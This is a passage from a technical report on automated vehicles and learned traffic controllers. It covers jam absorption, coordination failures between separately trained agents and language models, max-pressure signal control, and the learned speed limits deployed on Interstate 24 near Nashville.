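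The Nashville fleet was probably spread more thinly than this. Hayat and colleagues expected automated cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic. Even if all of them kept to three of the four lanes, as Ameli and colleagues describe, they would be at most 4 per cent of the vehicles in those lanes. At the lower end of the range, they would be almost two kilometres apart, leaving plenty of room for waves to grow back between them.

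Spacing between connected cars was also the main factor in *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020), a simulation study in which a few cars slow down to dissolve approaching waves. With 500 metres between connected cars, control eliminated close to 80 per cent of the delay if the controller had data on the whole road, and about 72 per cent if it relied on data from the connected cars. In one example, four connected cars reached a wave first but sent no data. The controller underestimated the wave's width, and the car assigned to dissolve it only partly did so.

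The sceptical case is strongest against claims that a single car can steady traffic. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) examines jam-absorption driving, in which one car slows down well before it reaches a wave, arrives as the wave clears and then speeds up. The review excludes the kind of smoothing that Stern and colleagues tested, because it usually involves controlling a larger share of the traffic. Its objections still matter for the RAV4, which was a single car dealing with a single wave.

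A car that slows down early packs the vehicles behind it more closely, which can set off a secondary wave, a problem that He and colleagues consider unresolved. Dutch engineers encountered it in 2010 when they lowered speed limits on a motorway to dissolve waves. The lower limits sometimes triggered new waves further back, although most of these disappeared after the engineers adjusted the system.

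He et al. also cite a theoretical limit on jam absorption. In one standard traffic model, absorption works only when fewer vehicles arrive than the road can carry. Under those conditions the wave would eventually shrink by itself, so the steady car only makes it disappear sooner. When more vehicles keep arriving, the slow region behind the steady car can last as long as the jam it replaced.

Removing a wave that occurs by itself in otherwise fast traffic could recover some lost throughput, because vehicles leave such a wave at a rate up to 25 per cent below the road's capacity. He and colleagues see no such clear drop in capacity where waves follow one another through already congested traffic, a common pattern on real motorways. They criticise many studies for simulating only one wave, and for using models so regular that traffic breaks down less easily than in reality.

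The reviewers think using one car to absorb a jam is practical enough to test, and mention that police cars on Californian motorways already swerve across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. But they find few field tests and call for clear rules to predict whether sending a car out will help.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that a few automated cars can steady human traffic. One steadily driven car can smooth traffic over a few hundred metres, and about 4 per cent of vehicles might be enough to reduce waves along a whole lane. These cars are more likely to reduce fuel use and hard braking than to shorten journeys, since throughput rose in two of the three ring runs but fell slightly in the third and in the motorway simulation.

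### Cars built to help the traffic behind them

The Nashville cars came from three manufacturers, but one consortium wrote the software that smoothed the traffic. Its members agreed in advance how the planner and the cars would exchange data, although trade secrets kept them from using the same sensor data and controls in every model. This was therefore a test of designs that one team tuned together. Like the test of Massow and colleagues' retrofitted cars, it shows that coordination can work across varied hardware but provides little evidence about what manufacturers would produce separately.

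In the fuel term of Lichtlé and colleagues' reward formula, the automated car's own fuel use gets one twenty-fifth of the weight, and the fuel use of the drivers behind it gets the rest. Carmakers have little incentive to weight other drivers so heavily. The automated car saves fuel too, but its driver has to put up with long gaps and frequent cut-ins.

Lichtlé and colleagues trained a single automated car among simulated human drivers and then copied its controller to other cars, so even cars with the same controller had little training with one another. They suggest training several cars together in future so that the controllers can cope with other automated cars and perhaps cooperate with them.

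Separate makers could also choose different target speeds. On the ring, raising the target from 7.5 to 8 m/s brought the wave back. If two companies ran their own planners and one recommended a slightly higher speed, its cars would catch up with the slower ones and brake. The Nashville test could not reveal this problem because all the cars that used a planner used the same one.

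## What goes wrong when controllers learn at the same time or learn apart

Lichtlé and colleagues trained their automated car among simulated drivers who followed the same formula throughout. Traffic conditions become less stable as more vehicles and signals run learned policies. Controllers that learn at the same time keep changing the conditions the others are learning about, and controllers that learn separately can develop behaviors that conflict when they operate together.

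### Every car's score depends on every car's policy

Researchers usually describe several learners in one place as a Markov game. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem*, use one to model a city's traffic signals. At each step the game is in a state $s$, such as the positions of all the cars, and each of $N$ agents chooses an action. Together, the actions determine each agent's reward $r_i$ and the probability of each possible next state. Agent $i$'s expected total reward is

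$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_i(s_t,a_{1,t},\dots,a_{N,t})\right]$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent $i$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because $J_i$ depends on all $N$ policies, one car's score can fall when another car's software changes. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing its policy alone.

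Suppose a northbound car and an eastbound car reach a crossing at the same moment, and each either goes or yields. The pair scores 1 if one goes and the other yields, 0 if both yield, and −10 if both go. If the other car yields with probability $q$, going scores $11q-10$ on average and yielding scores $1-q$. Going therefore scores higher on average only if the other car yields more than 11 times in 12.

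### How a learner's experience goes out of date

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment and learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, trained 16 simulated traffic signals this way. Each signal used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for every action in every state and makes a small correction after each step. For a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, these estimates converge on the true values if the learner keeps trying every action and gradually makes its corrections smaller.

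With several learners, the rules that each one experiences are no longer fixed. Let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of all agents except $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. The probability that agent $i$'s action leads to state $s'$ is then

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\;\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)$$

The physics of the road, $P$, stays the same, but the other agents' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, change whenever one of those agents learns something. Agent $i$ therefore faces a non-stationary environment, in which both its transition probabilities, $P_i$, and the average reward for each action change.

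At the crossing, suppose car B at first yields 98 per cent of the time and then, after further training, 85 per cent. Car A learns from a memory of past encounters, three-quarters of which date from before the change:

| Encounters | Average score when A goes | Average score when A yields |
|---|---|---|
| Before B changed | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| After B changed | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| All those in A's memory | 0.42 | 0.05 |

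Going still looks better in A's memory, although it now loses 0.65 points on average. Once A has collected enough new experience, it will start to yield more often, and then B's memory will be out of date. Alegre and colleagues note that the convergence guarantees for a single learner no longer hold, because each agent's best policy changes as the others' policies change. Independent learners often settle on good behaviour even without those guarantees.

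A learner can reduce the problem by giving old experience less weight. Zhang and colleagues' signal controllers discount each stored record more as it ages. Early in training, they also give less weight to poor results, which may come from a neighbour's experiments rather than their own choice. Both methods help a learner adapt to the others' changing behaviour, but they don't stop that behaviour from changing.

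### Remedies that need a single owner

More thorough remedies involve training the agents together. The simplest is to give them all the same policy. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) controls up to 64 simulated road users with one small neural network that learns from all their experience. An agent's partners still change during training, but only as the agent itself does.

Another approach is central training with separate execution. During training, a program called a critic receives every agent's observations and actions, and estimates how good each combination of actions is. Because the critic accounts for the other agents' actions, changes in their policies no longer look like changes in the road. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic. This approach is hard to scale because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number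 of agents. Alegre and colleagues' 16 signals, with two choices each, have 65,536 possible combinations.

Agents can also learn to send each other messages. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) describes cars that coordinate at junctions through "proto-plans", short lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The researchers trained the system with three cars and tested it with five. It succeeded in 94 of 100 five-car runs, and cars collided in the other six. All the cars ran the same control network, so a car from another maker would not be able to interpret the numbers.

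All these methods assume that one organisation controls every agent, at least during training. A city that owns all its signals can meet that condition, but competing carmakers could do so only by sharing policies, training data or a learned code. In practice, each company trains and updates its own product. Research on agents that learn together therefore provides little evidence about products made separately.

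### Two fleets that each pass their own tests

Controllers trained separately can fail together even after they have stopped learning. Suppose fleet A has learned "northbound goes" at a crossing and fleet B has learned "eastbound goes". Each fleet scores a perfect 1 among its own cars, and each rule is a Nash equilibrium. But when a northbound car from A meets an eastbound car from B, both go and the pair scores −10. When an eastbound car from A meets a northbound car from B, both yield and the pair scores 0. If the two cases are equally common, mixed pairs average −5.

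*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions through exactly this kind of comparison. Policies with compatible conventions score high together and policies with incompatible ones score low. A cross-play matrix, which lists the score of every pairing, makes the clash visible:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet A** | 1 | −5 |
| **Fleet B** | −5 | 1 |

A maker that tests only its own cars sees one cell of the table, on the diagonal.

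A small fleet can do a lot of damage. If B has 10 per cent of the cars and they mix at random, 18 per cent of encounters pair a car from A with a car from B, and the average score over all encounters falls from 1 to −0.08. Cars from A still average 0.4, while cars from B average −4.4, so B's maker has much more reason to change. If both makers react to the crashes by adopting the other's rule in the same update, the fleets still follow different rules and clash as badly as before.

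Priority rules prevent this at most real crossings, but they help less when two cars meet on a narrow street and one has to back up.

### Pairing agents trained apart

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what training method independent designers should agree on if their agents must work together with no chance to coordinate first. Their example was automated vehicles from several firms. They compared self-play, in which an agent trains and plays with copies of itself, with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

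Their main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method:

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
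| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The differences in the second column are almost impossible to predict from the first. In one mismatch between self-play agents, a player hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-play is the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose. During training it randomly relabels anything interchangeable in the game, such as the card colours, separately for each partner. The agent then maximises

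$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy with the labels changed. At the crossing, this would swap north and east half the time, so "northbound goes" would average −2 in training instead of 1. The best remaining policy is to go one time in 12, which averages only 0.08. Other-play can do better only if the situation contains a real difference between the cars, such as which one arrived first.

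Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed (the number that starts the random choices in training), so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

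Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that most later studies have nevertheless varied only the seed. To test whether this is misleading, they programmed other-play in 22 slightly different ways and kept the 11 versions that played another cooperative game well enough. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. The small differences in code did no harm, but every version used the same algorithm, which separate makers would have to agree to use.

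### Models from different makers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models built by different companies. In one game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off as a signal. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal. A correct guess wins 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5 and is the best choice if the players have no agreed code.

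Most pairs of models scored well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still chose "light on" for cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated "light on" as the natural code for dog, and the pair lost 10 points. The models came up with these conflicting conventions unprompted, whereas in the emergency-vehicle experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the researchers had chosen the conventions.

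Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself lowered performance. Without this instruction, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75 per cent of the time. With it, GPT-5.2 did so about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw. More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, but a model from the same family with about a trillion parameters did not.

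When the models shared a written principle telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently took the safe 5 points. The principle reduced failures in six of nine games for one model and in five for another. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. Competitors could adopt such a principle without revealing their models, but a driving policy trained by RL has no written instructions to add it to.

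### Learned drivers among unfamiliar ones

The largest driving experiment used varied training partners. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human data. One network controlled every road user in their simulator, Gigaflow, but each road user had its own randomly weighted rewards. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against traffic. An agent could not see the others' reward weights, so it had to cope with whatever they did.

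The policy then drove among unfamiliar simulated vehicles on three benchmarks and beat the best specialised systems on each. On Waymax, where the other cars used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. On CARLA, they attributed a third of all infractions to gridlocks caused by the benchmark's own cars, and treated these as benchmark limitations. But on a shared road, getting stuck among controllers designed by others is the failure that matters. The headline figure of over 3 million km between incidents was measured with the policy driving among its own copies.

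In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce this work with policies about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and got much worse results. In 63 tests, two copies of a policy approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. They never collided, but the convention they followed was not the one in the traffic code. The car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the tests, and hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one test.

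When driving among CARLA's cars, the policies got blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. Some of these were stand-offs in which the learned car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. Their policies scored about 30 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93, so the small scale of training may partly explain this weakness.

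Driving policies can fail in unfamiliar traffic for reasons other than local conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on human driving in Boston and ran it in simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In one scenario, two cars driven by copies of the policy drifted to their right and collided head-on. The success rate was 42 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in Boston. Mirroring the Singapore map to make traffic keep right raised the rate only to 44 per cent, so other differences, such as road layout and traffic density, probably mattered more. Further self-play on the Singapore map raised the success rate to over 90 per cent.

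### How far human data helps

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving a self-play policy needs. They first trained a simple model to imitate recorded drivers. During self-play, the policy then paid a penalty for straying from what the imitation model would do. The researchers tested the results in 10,000 new scenarios, both among copies and among replays of recorded human traffic:

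| Training | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Collisions among copies | Drove off the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| An imitation-based system with 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, although the cars left the road more often. Human data without self-play worked less well, and copies of the imitation-based system collided with each other more often than with replayed human drivers. A policy that drives like humans can therefore still be incompatible with copies of itself.

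The replayed drivers could not react to the learned car, so they were an imperfect substitute for real drivers. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault collision rate for policies with human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Some of those collisions were nearly impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut in abruptly.

Human data might also make different companies' cars more compatible, since local driving habits give every company the same reference. None of these driving studies tested this, because none paired learned policies from two different companies.

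## Learned traffic signals and speed limits

Traffic signals can interfere with each other even when one city owns and trains them all. Each signal sends traffic on to the next, so one that clears its own junction quickly can cause a jam at the next junction.

### What a learned signal measures, chooses and earns

A traffic signal switches between phases, which are sets of movements that can have a green light together without their paths crossing. One phase might let traffic from the north and south go straight, and another might do the same for traffic from the east and west. In a learned signal, a trained policy picks the phase.

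Alegre and colleagues simulated a simple example with 16 signals. Every five seconds, each signal receives the current phase, the time since it turned green, and, for each phase, how full the incoming lanes are and how much of that traffic is in a stationary queue. It then keeps the phase or changes it. Fixed rules require a green light to last at least 10 seconds and at most about 50, with two seconds of yellow at every change.

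The reward is

$$r_t = W_t - W_{t+1}$$

where $W_t$ is the total time that the cars now on the incoming roads have spent waiting there. When a car that has waited 40 seconds leaves, those 40 seconds drop out of the total. The signal earns the same reward whether the car then drives on freely or joins a queue on the next road.

Traffic signals depend heavily on good detectors. When researchers removed the data on how full the lanes were, a signal could no longer detect approaching cars, and its performance seemed to suffer more than it did when the traffic pattern changed.

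Other designs differ in what the signal can control and how its reward is calculated. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites an earlier survey in which 62 per cent of studies let the signal choose the next phase and its length, while 32 per cent had it adjust a repeating cycle. Queue length was the most common basis for the reward, at 30 per cent, followed by delay at 13 per cent.

*Unicorn* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalises each signal for queues on the roads leaving its junction as well as those entering it. One signal's outgoing road is the next signal's incoming road, so a queue there incurs a penalty for both signals.

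### How a green light blocks the junction behind it

Spillback occurs when a queue fills the road between two junctions and reaches the one behind. Suppose a single-lane road between two signals holds 20 cars, which at 7 metres per car makes it 140 metres long. In each cycle, the upstream signal sends 30 cars and the downstream signal clears 18. If cars enter and leave at a steady rate, the road gains 12 cars per cycle and fills two-thirds of the way through the second:

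| Cycle | Cars on the road at the start | Cars that enter | Cars that leave | Cars on the road at the end | New arrivals that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 26 | 18 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 12 |

If the downstream light is red when the first group arrives, the road can fill in the first cycle.

When the road ahead is full, some drivers with a green light may still enter the junction and stop in the middle of it. They then block the cross street's traffic when its light turns green. The cross street fills up and can block the previous junction along it. If the full roads form a loop around a block, the traffic on each road is waiting for the next road to clear, and nobody can move.

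From the third cycle on, a green light long enough for 30 cars lets only 18 through. The upstream signal could have given the other 40 per cent of that green time to the cross street without sending fewer cars downstream. But a signal rewarded for clearing its own queue gets a larger reward for sending 30 cars than 18, at least in the first cycle.

*Unicorn*'s penalty for outgoing queues helps, but it comes late. The detectors cover the 50 metres of each road nearest the junction, so a queue growing back from the far end of a 140-metre road reaches them only when it is about 13 cars long. In the example, the queue is 12 cars long after the first cycle, so the upstream signal has not yet received a penalty, and the road fills in the next cycle. A signal can still learn to hold traffic back in time, because training also takes later penalties into account.

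### The max-pressure rule

Engineers had a remedy for this before they had learned signals. The max-pressure rule gives the green light to the movement with the largest difference between the queue waiting to make it and the queue on the road ahead. Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, define the pressure of movement $a$ in a form that, for simple counts of cars, is

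$$p_a = z_a - \sum_b r_b\,z_b$$

Here $z_a$ is the number of cars queuing for the movement, $b$ runs over the movements available at the end of the next road, and $r_b$ is the share of cars that will take each one. A phase's score is the sum of its movements' pressures, each multiplied by the rate at which cars could get through.

Suppose 25 cars are waiting to enter the road in the example, which already holds 18, and all of them will go straight on. The pressure is 25 minus 18, or 7. On the cross street, 10 cars are waiting and the road ahead holds one, so the pressure is 9. If both streets discharge cars at the same rate, max pressure gives the cross street the green light, while a rule based only on the number of waiting cars would give it to the queue of 25. Once the road ahead is full, no cars can enter it, so that movement adds nothing to its phase's score.

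Each signal needs data only from the roads that meet at its junction, yet the rule comes with a guarantee for the whole network, which Zhu and Tan call strong stability. Let $N(t)$ be the expected number of cars at time $t$, including those waiting to enter the network. Strong stability means that the average of this number over a period of length $T$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T N(t)\,dt,$$

stays below some fixed limit however long the period is. The queues outside the network are the ones that matter, because a road inside it can hold only so many cars.

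The proof tracks a single number that grows with the square of the outside queues. Max pressure picks the phases that reduce this number fastest, to within a bounded error. If any way of running the signals could keep the queues from growing without limit, max pressure can too.

The guarantee assumes that cars arrive at a steady average rate, that the share of cars turning each way is known, and that no phase stays red beyond a maximum time. Most importantly, it assumes that some way of running the signals can handle the demand with capacity to spare, whatever state the traffic is in. This last assumption is strong, because in complete gridlock no signal setting can move any cars. The theorem therefore assumes that the network can always recover, and does not prove that max pressure prevents gridlock.

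A stable network can still be slow. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) simulated 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Trips averaged 551 seconds with a max-pressure rule and 295 seconds with a fixed timetable. The simulated max-pressure rule may not have met all of Zhu and Tan's conditions, but their theorem does not limit trip times even when those conditions are met.

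### Learning without losing the guarantee

A policy that picks the phases directly does not have the guarantee, even if its reward is based on pressure. Zhu and Tan's method keeps the guarantee by limiting what the policy decides.

Each signal calculates two pressure scores for every phase. One uses the number of cars per metre of road, measured by fixed detectors. The other uses the time that connected cars have spent on the road, so drivers who have been stuck for a long time count for more. The signal rescales both sets of scores from 0 to 1, and the learned policy sets only how much weight each set gets.

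For example, three phases might score 1, 0.8 and 0 on the number of cars, and 0, 0.9 and 1 on travel time. With equal weights, the totals are 0.5, 0.85 and 0.5, so the second phase wins. If travel time gets a weight of 0.1, the first phase wins with a total of 0.9.

Whatever weights the policy sets, the signal still makes a max-pressure decision, based on a blend of two valid measures of congestion. Neighbouring signals may use different weights and so calculate different congestion values for the road between them. The road can hold only so many cars, which limits the difference, and the proof shows that it is too small to upset stability in the long run. A badly trained policy could therefore make trips slower, but the stability guarantee would still hold.

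In simulations of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, the method cut average delay by 15.6 per cent compared with the score based on car numbers alone, and by 8.6 per cent compared with the travel-time score. The learned weights cut delay by about 7 per cent compared with the best fixed blend of the two scores. On a second network not used to train the policy, delay was only 2.4 per cent higher than with a policy trained on that network.

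### Independent learners on easy and hard networks

The *Unicorn* paper compares independent learners in simulation with coordinated methods, which give a signal information about its neighbours, at least during training. In the table, IDQN and IPPO are independent learners. CoLight's signals take account of information from their neighbours, and Unicorn's training takes account of the phases that neighbours choose. The figures are average trip times in seconds:

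| Network | Junctions | IDQN | IPPO | CoLight | Unicorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with light traffic | 16 | 178 | 164 | 170 | 165 |
| Cologne | 8 | 93 | 89 | 97 | 90 |
| Arterial grid with heavier traffic | 16 | 659 | 1,653 | 371 | 264 |
| Ingolstadt | 21 | 380 | 932 | 381 | 253 |

On the first two networks, independent learners do as well as coordinated ones. On the arterial grid they do much worse, and only about a fifth as many cars finish their trips with IPPO as with Unicorn. Light traffic leaves enough room on the roads between junctions that one signal's mistakes rarely affect the next, but in heavy traffic they do.

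The pattern has exceptions. IDQN tied with CoLight in Ingolstadt. FMA2C, in which regional "manager" programs set goals for the individual signals, took 285 seconds on the easy grid, much longer than either independent learner. Sharing one policy among all the signals does not guarantee a low time either. MPLight does this and took 882 seconds in Ingolstadt.

Trip times can also be short even when waits are long. On a network based on Monaco, Unicorn had the shortest trips, but cars stood still for an average of 113 seconds at a time, compared with 66 under a fixed timetable.

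Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, attribute such problems to signals that act short-sightedly because each measures only its own traffic. Their method estimates which neighbours matter most at a given moment and judges each signal's choices partly by their effect on those neighbours. CoordLight had the shortest average travel times in their simulations of up to 196 junctions.

### When a crash blocks a lane

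These comparisons use ordinary traffic. Nguyen and colleagues added two random incidents to each simulated hour, each blocking one or more lanes. Their simulated drivers could find out about an incident and choose another route, slow down as they passed it, or change lanes early.

They compared learned signals with simple rules, including a greedy rule that gives the green light to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. Average travel times in seconds were:

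| Controller | 16-junction grid, normal | Grid, with incidents | Ingolstadt, normal | Ingolstadt, with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 145 | 161 | 302 | 334 |
| Max pressure | 160 | 182 | 551 | 551 |
| Fixed timetable | 205 | 214 | 295 | 309 |
| IDQN (independent) | 146 | 192 | 243 | 263 |
| IPPO (independent) | 224 | 271 | 310 | 337 |
| MPLight (shared policy) | 160 | 187 | 285 | 307 |
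| FMA2C (managers) | 216 | 234 | 253 | 282 |

On the grid, every learned method performed worse than the greedy rule when there were incidents. IDQN matched the greedy rule in normal traffic, but incidents lengthened trips by 32 per cent under IDQN and 11 per cent under the greedy rule. The learned methods' figures also overstate their typical performance, because they come from each method's best stretch of training.

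In Ingolstadt, by contrast, IDQN, MPLight and FMA2C all beat the greedy rule with and without incidents, and the best of them was an independent learner. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a learned policy has more to exploit in an irregular city than on a uniform grid, where simple rules are good enough. Yet on a three-junction road in Cologne, a fixed timetable beat every learned method in both conditions.

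Policies trained in normal traffic often performed better in new incidents than policies trained on incidents, perhaps because the latter had adapted too closely to the specific blockages in their training. The researchers conclude that current methods are not ready for reliable use on real streets.

Unusual demand can make a learned signal perform worse even when it has no neighbours. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a single junction, where a learned signal cut delay by 11 to 32 per cent compared with a well-tuned conventional signal that responds to detectors. A policy trained on one traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed a lot, but one trained on varied patterns outperformed the conventional signal throughout.

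Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, first trained nine signals with a shared policy on perfectly even traffic. They then trained a second program to find the mixtures of traffic that made drivers wait longest, and retrained the signals on those mixtures. This shortened queues by up to 51 per cent in the scenario where the signals had performed worst.

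### Signals from different vendors

None of these studies put signals from different vendors, or signals trained separately, on the same streets. Even the "independent" learners trained side by side in one simulation, so each adapted to the neighbouring signals it would later work with. The results do not show what would happen where a road passes from one city's signals to another's.

Two vendors' signal controllers could be mismatched in something as basic as how they number phases. The *Unicorn* paper notes that the same phase number can mean "straight on" at one junction and "turn left" at the next. The signals in *Unicorn* share a format that prevents this confusion, but two vendors would first have to agree on one.

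Testing for such clashes would take little effort. Researchers could train two sets of signals in separate simulations, give each set half of a grid, and compare the resulting traffic with the traffic under each set alone. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison with separately trained card-playing agents.

Zhu and Tan's theorem already covers part of this problem. It holds even when a different policy sets the weights at each junction, so two vendors could train their policies separately and keep the guarantee. They would still have to use the same pressure scores and exchange data about the roads between their junctions.

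### Sixty-seven learned speed limits

Chen and colleagues knew of no learned signal controller in real use in 2022. Learned speed limits were deployed first, on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the site of the 100-car test. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has set the limits on 17 miles of the motorway since 8 March 2024. Each of the 67 overhead signs, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, has its own controller. The signs are about half a mile apart. More than 160,000 vehicles use the road on an average day.

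The signs are meant to slow drivers down before they reach a queue. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It uses five numbers:

- the traffic speed just past its own sign, and how densely vehicles occupy the road there;
- the same two figures for the next sign upstream;
- the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen.

The traffic figures come from roadside radar and average the last 90 seconds.

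All 67 controllers run copies of one policy. The researchers trained it in a simulator with eight controllers on seven miles of road, where a busy slip road caused a jam. The reward penalised high limits in congested traffic and encouraged both high limits on clear roads and limits that step down smoothly towards the back of a queue. The researchers assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, though those who obey also slow the drivers behind them.

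The controllers on the road choose their speed limits in sequence, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each of the others knows the limit ahead before it chooses. This order suits the problem because queues grow upstream and warnings have to travel the same way. It also removes the guesswork that made two cars clash at a crossing in the earlier example. The controllers use a policy already trained in a simulator, so none of them has to adapt to neighbours that are still learning.

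### Masks and guards

Under American rules, speed limits warning of slower traffic may drop by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. Training encouraged compliance but could not ensure it, so the researchers used action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. If a sign shows 30, the next controller upstream can choose only 30 or 40, and the one behind it can choose no more than 50. A driver approaching a queue might pass signs showing 60, 50, 40 and 30. Limits may rise by any amount once traffic speeds up again.

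Three guards then check the result:

1. *Speed matching* corrects limits that are far from the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30 on a fast-moving road, the guard raises the limit, but still keeps to the 10 mph rule.
2. *Maximum limits* cap the figure where the road's normal limit is below 70, or where operators have lowered it for roadworks.
3. *Debouncing* removes a single high limit between two lower ones. If successive signs would show 30, 60 and 50, the middle one becomes 50.

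Between March and September 2024 the system made 34,032,683 decisions, which the paper rounds to 35 million. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy was in direct control up to 98 per cent of the time, which means that the guards changed about 2 per cent of its decisions. That figure leaves out signs where the normal limit is below 70. Their results also allow a fuller comparison:

| Share of decisions that the guards changed | Westbound | Eastbound |
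|---|---|---|
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| All signs, all day | 18.7% | 12.6% |

Most of the extra changes in the last row are harmless, since the policy selects 70 on an empty road and the guard posts 55 or 65 instead. The peak-hour figures are more informative because the guards intervene most in heavy traffic, when the choice of limit matters most. None of these figures include cases where the mask ruled out the policy's first choice.

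The arrangement works because one operator runs every sign. The controller furthest downstream has no neighbour ahead, so it treats the limit beyond it as the normal maximum. If another company ran the next stretch of road and its first sign showed 30, the mask would not stop this controller from posting 70 just before that sign. Only the controller's own traffic readings could bring its limit down.

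### Better warnings

The learned system replaced a fixed-rule system, which the researchers kept running in the background for comparison. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, they checked whether a sign showed 30 mph whenever traffic slowed to below 30 mph before the next sign. The learned system did so 88.6 per cent of the time, and the old one would have done so 74.4 per cent of the time. Both had false-warning rates under 2 per cent.

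This test used the roadside cameras that had tracked the RAV4 in the 100-car test. When the researchers instead scored the learned system against the same radar data it used to choose speed limits, its success rate was 98 per cent. Checking a controller only against its own input data can overstate how well it works.

The learned system also reacted to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the old program. Reports at the traffic control centre took more than nine minutes. Some staff now treat an unexplained drop in the speed limits as a sign that something has happened.

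### Whether crashes fell

Zhang and colleagues report that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. They compared the year before variable limits began, on 20 June 2023, with the year after. For each crash, they asked whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit or, in the earlier year, would have been:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
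| Sign active (limit reduced) | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
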